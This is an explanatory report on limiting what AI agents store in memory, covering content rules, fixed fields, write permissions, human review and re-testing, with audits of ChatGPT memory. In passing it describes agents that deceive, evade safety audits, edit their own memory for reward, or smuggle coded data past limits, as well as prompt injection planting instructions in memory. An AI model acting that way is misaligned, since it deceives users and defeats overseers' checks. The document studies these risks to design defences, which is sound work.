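Privacy law hardly restricts an agent's skills, because a guide to breaking into a server need not contain personal data. But privacy rules are the only content limits that researchers have checked against large numbers of real memories, so they provide the best evidence of how well such limits work in practice.

OpenAI set rules of this kind for ChatGPT in 2024. It said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that it was steering the system away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user explicitly asked. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also designed the memory feature to refuse to save passwords and passport numbers.

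In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users who had donated copies of their data. ChatGPT had saved all but 84 of the memories (96%) without an explicit request. The researchers found that 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and that 7%, or about 140, contained data from its specially protected categories, which include health and religion. Even if all 84 requested memories were among those 140, ChatGPT saved more than 50 sensitive memories without being asked, contrary to the rule.

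The true share could be well above or below 7%, because a language model, GPT-4o, did the labelling. On a sample of 100 memories, two human annotators agreed with the model 74% of the time on average, and with each other 88% of the time. Both annotators had the same legal definitions and instructions, so their disagreements also show how hard the rule is to apply.

A larger and less formal audit, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, looked for more specific violations. Garimella had GPT-5 label 12,112 memories from 766 users, and it classed 84 (0.7%) as highly sensitive. This category was much narrower than the one Dash and colleagues used, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results. One entry contained a working database username and password from a student's homework, and another contained a working access token for a company's analytics. Garimella also found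 23 entries with medical records, and the ones he checked gave details such as the names and doses of drugs. Another 703 memories identified people other than the user, and those people had no way of knowing the memories existed.

Two credentials in 12,112 entries is a low rate, although the audit does not show how many others the system rejected. Credentials are relatively easy to recognise, yet the filter seems to have missed these two. Even a rare failure matters because a single credential can give access to an account.

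OpenAI has since described the feature more cautiously. In its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, it tells users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory. Deleting a saved memory does not delete the original conversation, and ChatGPT may draw on that conversation again if the user has allowed it to refer to past chats. A user who wants to remove a fact therefore has to delete it from every source.

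The moment when an agent writes a memory has also become harder to define. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations and revises it over time, for example by changing a planned trip into a past one. A check on what is stored would have to examine every revision, including conclusions the user never stated in any single conversation.

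A ban on storing strategies would be even harder to audit. An auditor can test a suspected password by trying it, but has no comparable way to tell whether "The upload server rejects files over 5 MB" is a fact or a strategy.

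## Limiting the format of memory and who may write it, compared with limiting its size

A format limit restricts the form an entry must take, and an authorship limit restricts who may write, approve or delete entries. Software can easily check whether an entry comes from a list of permitted values or whether a particular person has approved it, though it may not be able to tell a fact from a strategy.

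### DeChant's four principles

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) proposed four principles that limit both the format of memory and who may write it, for agents that remember events they took part in. Under these principles, users should be able to understand an agent's memories, add or delete them, and separate them from the rest of the system, while the agent should not be able to edit them.

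He expects agents to increasingly work unobserved, so people will need a record they can read. Raw video would often be too bulky, so he accepts compressed memories if the system can summarise them and answer questions such as "what was different this time?" Users would then have to trust the summaries, which is a weaker safeguard than reading the memories themselves.

Users might delete a memory to protect someone's privacy or to stop the agent from repeating an action, and they might add examples for it to follow or avoid. Complete deletion requires memory that can be detached from the model, because methods for removing information from a model's weights are still unreliable. A text file meets this requirement, but an adapter trained on an agent's records meets it only in part, since a user can remove the whole adapter but not a single memory inside it. The ban on agents editing their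 own memory is meant to prevent cheating. If an agent's reward depends on what its memory shows, the agent could get more reward by changing the record instead of its behavior.

DeChant names four risks of memory. An agent that remembers what it has done and what it has told people can keep up a complicated deception. It may retain things its users want it to forget, or learn when safety audits happen and evade them. It may also use memories in ways nobody foresaw. For example, a household robot that saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour might later enter the neighbour's flat to get some, without understanding that the owner had asked permission.

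His evidence is mostly indirect. For example, he cites a simulation in which GPT-4 used strategic deception about three times as often with a scratchpad as without one. But the scratchpad held its reasoning about the current task, not memories of earlier sessions.

DeChant also expects memory to make agents safer, because it can help people monitor agents and explain their actions. An authority could inspect an agent's memories to check that nobody was using a civilian system for military purposes. He adds that it is unusually easy to keep an agent from knowing its own history, whereas an agent with internet access can look up almost any public information.

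### When an accurate memory misleads

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, cite DeChant and describe a case much like the borrowed sugar. They simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

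A ban on editing would not have prevented this, because the memory was accurate. The agent had granted the refund, and the customer had rated it highly. A user could have deleted the memory, but only after noticing that an accurate record of a satisfied customer could be dangerous.

In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote past experiences for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Seven models behaved unsafely 71.8% of the time on average with these experiences in their prompts, and never without them. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the rate to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the experiences themselves, so these figures show how easily memories can mislead a model but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

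DeChant's ban on editing also conflicts with a size cap on notes that the agent manages itself. When Hermes Agent's notes file is full, the agent has to shorten or remove entries, which the ban would forbid. Some later designs avoid the conflict by dividing memory into two parts. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) has a log of events that nobody can alter and a second memory that can change, and the software checks each change before saving it. *ECHO* (2026) similarly keeps the record of events separate from interpretations of them. A cap could then apply to the changeable part while the log kept growing for human inspectors, as long as the agent could not search the log.

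*MutMem* (2026) uses digital signatures to show who authorised a change to a memory and whether anyone has tampered with it. A signature does not show that the memory is true, as the paper acknowledges.

### Who may write

DeChant recognised some tension between letting users edit memories easily and preventing the agent from doing so. File permissions can resolve much of it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service that lets developers attach a memory store as read-only, so the file system rejects any change the agent attempts. When an agent edits a writable store, the service keeps a permanent copy of each version, so a person can see what changed and restore the earlier text.

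Memory stores in Claude Managed Agents are writable by default. Anthropic warns that malicious text on a web page could cause an agent to save harmful instructions, which later sessions would then trust. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organisation and a writable one for each user. A bad note from one user's session then can't reach other users.

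The agents then can't share useful lessons either, unless somebody copies them into the common store. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes software that does this automatically by splitting each record of an agent's work into reusable and protected parts and sending them to separate writers. A writer that has seen protected content never writes a shared entry, so the method doesn't rely on writers to label their own notes correctly, but the software still has to split each record correctly.

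### Fixed fields

The strictest format limit replaces free text with a form. Suppose an agent's store has 20 fields, each with 16 permitted values. A choice among 16 values carries 4 bits, so the whole store holds:

20 × log₂ 16 = 80 bits

Suppose an agent's memory consists of fields whose possible values are set by a designer, and that together they hold as much information as ten one-byte characters. One field might record which of 16 products draws the most complaints, and another the most common cause of late deliveries. Ten characters of free text can hold the instruction "Refund all", a random password, or a short link to a document of any length. The fields can't express any of these openly unless the designer included them as values.

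With free text, the model interprets each entry, and nobody can list in advance every way it might interpret ten characters. With 20 fixed fields that each have 16 possible values, there are only 320 individual settings, and a developer can read and test all of them before release. Tests can't cover every combination, because there are 48,640 ways to set two fields at once and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible states of the whole store, but each state still has a meaning that someone chose in advance.

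This advantage depends on the choice of fields. If a field for "offer that earns the best ratings" allowed the value "refund", the agent could store the mistaken lesson from Shao and colleagues' simulation in 4 bits. If the designer leaves out a field for something important, the agent can't record it.

The agent could also use the fields to encode other information. If ten of the 16 values stood for the digits 0 to 9, the 20 fields could hold two eight-digit account numbers, with four fields to spare. A more efficient code could hold three. A later session would have to know the code, and the agent would have nowhere else to write it down, although two sessions of the same model might think of the same simple code. The counting bound still applies, so the agent can never store more than 80 bits at a time. A developer can make such codes harder to use by having ordinary software fill in any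 field it can calculate, such as the product with the most complaints.

Existing systems with structured memory are usually much less strict. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) distinguishes free-text memories, such as "User is vegetarian and dairy-free", from typed relations, such as "lives in" or "works at". Typed relations fix the name of the relation but usually leave the town or employer open. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) goes further by specifying fields, permitted values and constraints in advance. In one example, the memory must record that a service uses the Redis database and, separately, that the developers rejected Postgres.

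That paper uses fixed fields mainly to make sure that the agent keeps certain facts. A safety rule would have to make sure that the agent keeps nothing else. A single field that accepts any text would defeat that rule, and so would letting the agent add fields. *To Know is to Construct* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory whose structure expands when the agent encounters new concepts, which helps the agent adapt but leaves the developer without a fixed list of fields to test.

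Fixed fields also lose detail. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that text preserves rich meaning and suits language models well, while memories stored as linked facts can lose finer context. An agent that discovers a new fault in a kettle can describe it in a sentence of text, but with fixed fields it can't record the fault until somebody adds a value for it.

### What a human reviewer can check

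A person can approve free text that nobody would have thought to put on a fixed list. Hermes Agent has a setting, off by default, that holds each new note until the user approves it. Nous Research says the notes file typically contains 8 to 15 entries, and a new entry is short enough for the software to show in full. If an existing entry changes while an edit to it is waiting for approval, the software does not apply the edit.

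Skills are too long for this, so the reviewer sees a list with one line per proposed change and has to open the full comparison separately, according to Nous Research. Both lists have a command that approves everything at once, which a busy user may be tempted to use. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for such reviews, so that they work the same way across memory systems. A person sees what would change before the agent writes, deletes or merges an entry, but by default not when an old entry expires.

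Controls on the format of memory and who may write it are uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that most memory systems decide what to save by a fixed procedure. It also describes a 2023 exception that let users see, edit, delete and share an agent's memories as objects on a screen.

The time a review takes depends on the size of the store. The table assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

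| What the reviewer reads | Characters | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent's full notes file | 2,200 | 1.5 minutes |
| Main file of a typical skill | 8,000 to 14,000 | 5 to 9 minutes |
| Main file of the longest permitted skill | 100,000 | over an hour |
| A full memory store in Anthropic's service | 200 million | about 2,200 hours |

The last row follows from Anthropic's limits of 2,000 memories per store and 100 kilobytes per memory. An agent can use up to eight stores at once.

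If two entries that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, a reviewer has to check pairs of entries as well as each entry. Fifteen entries form 105 pairs, which a person could check in an afternoon, but two thousand entries form about two million pairs.

A strong argument for a size cap, such as 2,200 characters, is that a person can read everything the agent has kept, and read it again after an incident. This holds even if a few bytes can greatly increase an agent's ability, though a cap doesn't make every possible note safe. An agent short of space may also resort to abbreviations that only another session can decipher, so a cap meant to help reviewers should come with a rule that entries be in plain sentences.

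A reviewer will usually recognise a password or an instruction to refund everyone, but will find it much harder to judge whether a plausible statement is true. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents had saved about proposals that their users never acknowledged. The agents had recorded 86% to 100% of these proposals as confirmed information or facts about the user. A shop employee who reviews the note "The customer agreed to a replacement" will see nothing wrong with it, even if the customer never replied. The customer would notice the error but doesn't review the note.

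The employee could check the original conversation, but *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that the support for a memory may be spread over many earlier exchanges, and the agent may cite only some of them. Its auditing method uses up to 16 passages per memory. If each passage had 500 characters, a person would need more than five minutes to read all 16 and check a single sentence.

Developers also can't easily predict what an agent will do with a memory. *MemoSync* (2026) tells them afterwards whether each memory changed what the agent did, had no visible effect, didn't apply, or was violated. In one example, a stored rule required prices in whole cents, but the agent entered 12.50 instead of 1250. MemoSync reported the problem, and the developer made the rule mandatory for the next run. A coding agent writes these reports in a separate conversation, so they can also be wrong. *Memory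 as Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on months of software development with persistent memory, recommends that fixed code make all such checks and that a model never judge the health of its own memory.

### Five rules for one support agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers for six months. The agent handles 50 conversations a day, or about 9,000 in total, and proposes five notes a day, or about 900. It can issue refunds, and its notes are its only lasting storage. Among other things, it might try to save a tip about a kettle lid that sticks, a list of customers, a supplier's password it saw in an email, and the lesson that refunds earn high ratings.

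| Rule | What it stops | What it lets through | How to check compliance | Cost over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size cap of 2,200 bytes | a list of more than about 200 customers | the password and the refund lesson | software counts the bytes | almost no money, but the agent may have to drop useful tips |
| Content limit: no customer data or passwords | most customer records and passwords | the refund lesson, and forbidden notes that the classifier misses | people check a sample of accepted notes | some useful notes rejected by mistake |
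| 20 fixed fields with 16 values each | anything the fields can't express, including the kettle tip if nobody foresaw it | bad lessons that match a permitted value, and up to 80 bits in code | software compares each value with the list | designing the fields and adding values for new problems |
| Human approval of every note | notes that the reviewer recognises as private or harmful | plausible errors, and facts with uses the reviewer doesn't foresee | approval records, and bad notes planted to test the reviewers | 15 hours at one minute per note, 75 hours at five |
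| Monthly re-testing | further use of a store that fails a test | anything the tests don't cover, and harm between tests | test records that identify the exact store tested | about $5,500 |

At the rates assumed earlier, the content checks will miss about one forbidden note in six months. Re-testing takes seven rounds, six with the store and one without it. Each round costs $780, at the earlier price of $1.30 per attempt.

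The refund lesson is the hardest of the four to catch. It fits within the size cap and contains no private data. A reviewer would probably reject "Offer refunds early to get good ratings", but might approve "Refunded a late order on 3 May; the customer gave five stars". Re-testing is more likely to catch the lesson, because a test with unreasonable refund requests can detect the change in behaviour however the agent worded it.

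Monthly tests could be too late. If the agent saves the lesson just after one test, it may handle 1,500 conversations before the next. Shao and colleagues tested their agent after every ten rounds. But if the shop gave its agent ten test requests after every ten conversations, it would need as many test requests as customer conversations.

### Which combinations cover each other's gaps

The shop could instead test the agent whenever its notes are about to change. New notes would wait in a queue until the end of the week, when a reviewer would reject the bad ones. The shop would then test the agent with the remaining notes and put them into use only if the agent passed. The refund lesson would have to get past both the reviewer and the test before it could affect a customer.

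A full test every week would cost about $20,000 over the six months, but a short test with ten unreasonable refund requests would cost about $13 each time. If a new note led the agent to grant half of such requests, the short test would miss the problem less than once in a thousand times. If the agent granted only one in ten, the short test would miss it 35% of the time, so the shop would still need to run the full test occasionally.

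Approval and re-testing work well together because they catch different problems. A test of refund requests can't reveal that the agent has saved a supplier's password, but a reviewer will see it at once. The size cap keeps the reviewer's job manageable, since rereading the whole store every week would take about 40 minutes in total over the six months. In doing so, the reviewer might notice notes that are outdated or harmful in combination.

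Combining a content limit with a size cap requires less human work because software can enforce both. The cap limits how many customer records can accumulate when the classifier fails, and the classifier catches most of the passwords that a cap would let through. Neither addresses the refund lesson. Adding human approval provides limited extra protection because a reviewer and a classifier both assess the wording of a note and may accept the same plausible mistakes.

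Fixed fields make re-testing more thorough, because testers can set each of the 320 values in turn and see what the agent does. If the shop used them for everything, it would lose useful notes such as the kettle tip. It could instead use them only for refund policy, with ordinary software enforcing the limit the fields specify, and let the agent keep other lessons as short, approved notes. A misleading note might then still make the agent too willing to offer refunds, but it could not raise the amount the agent can pay out.
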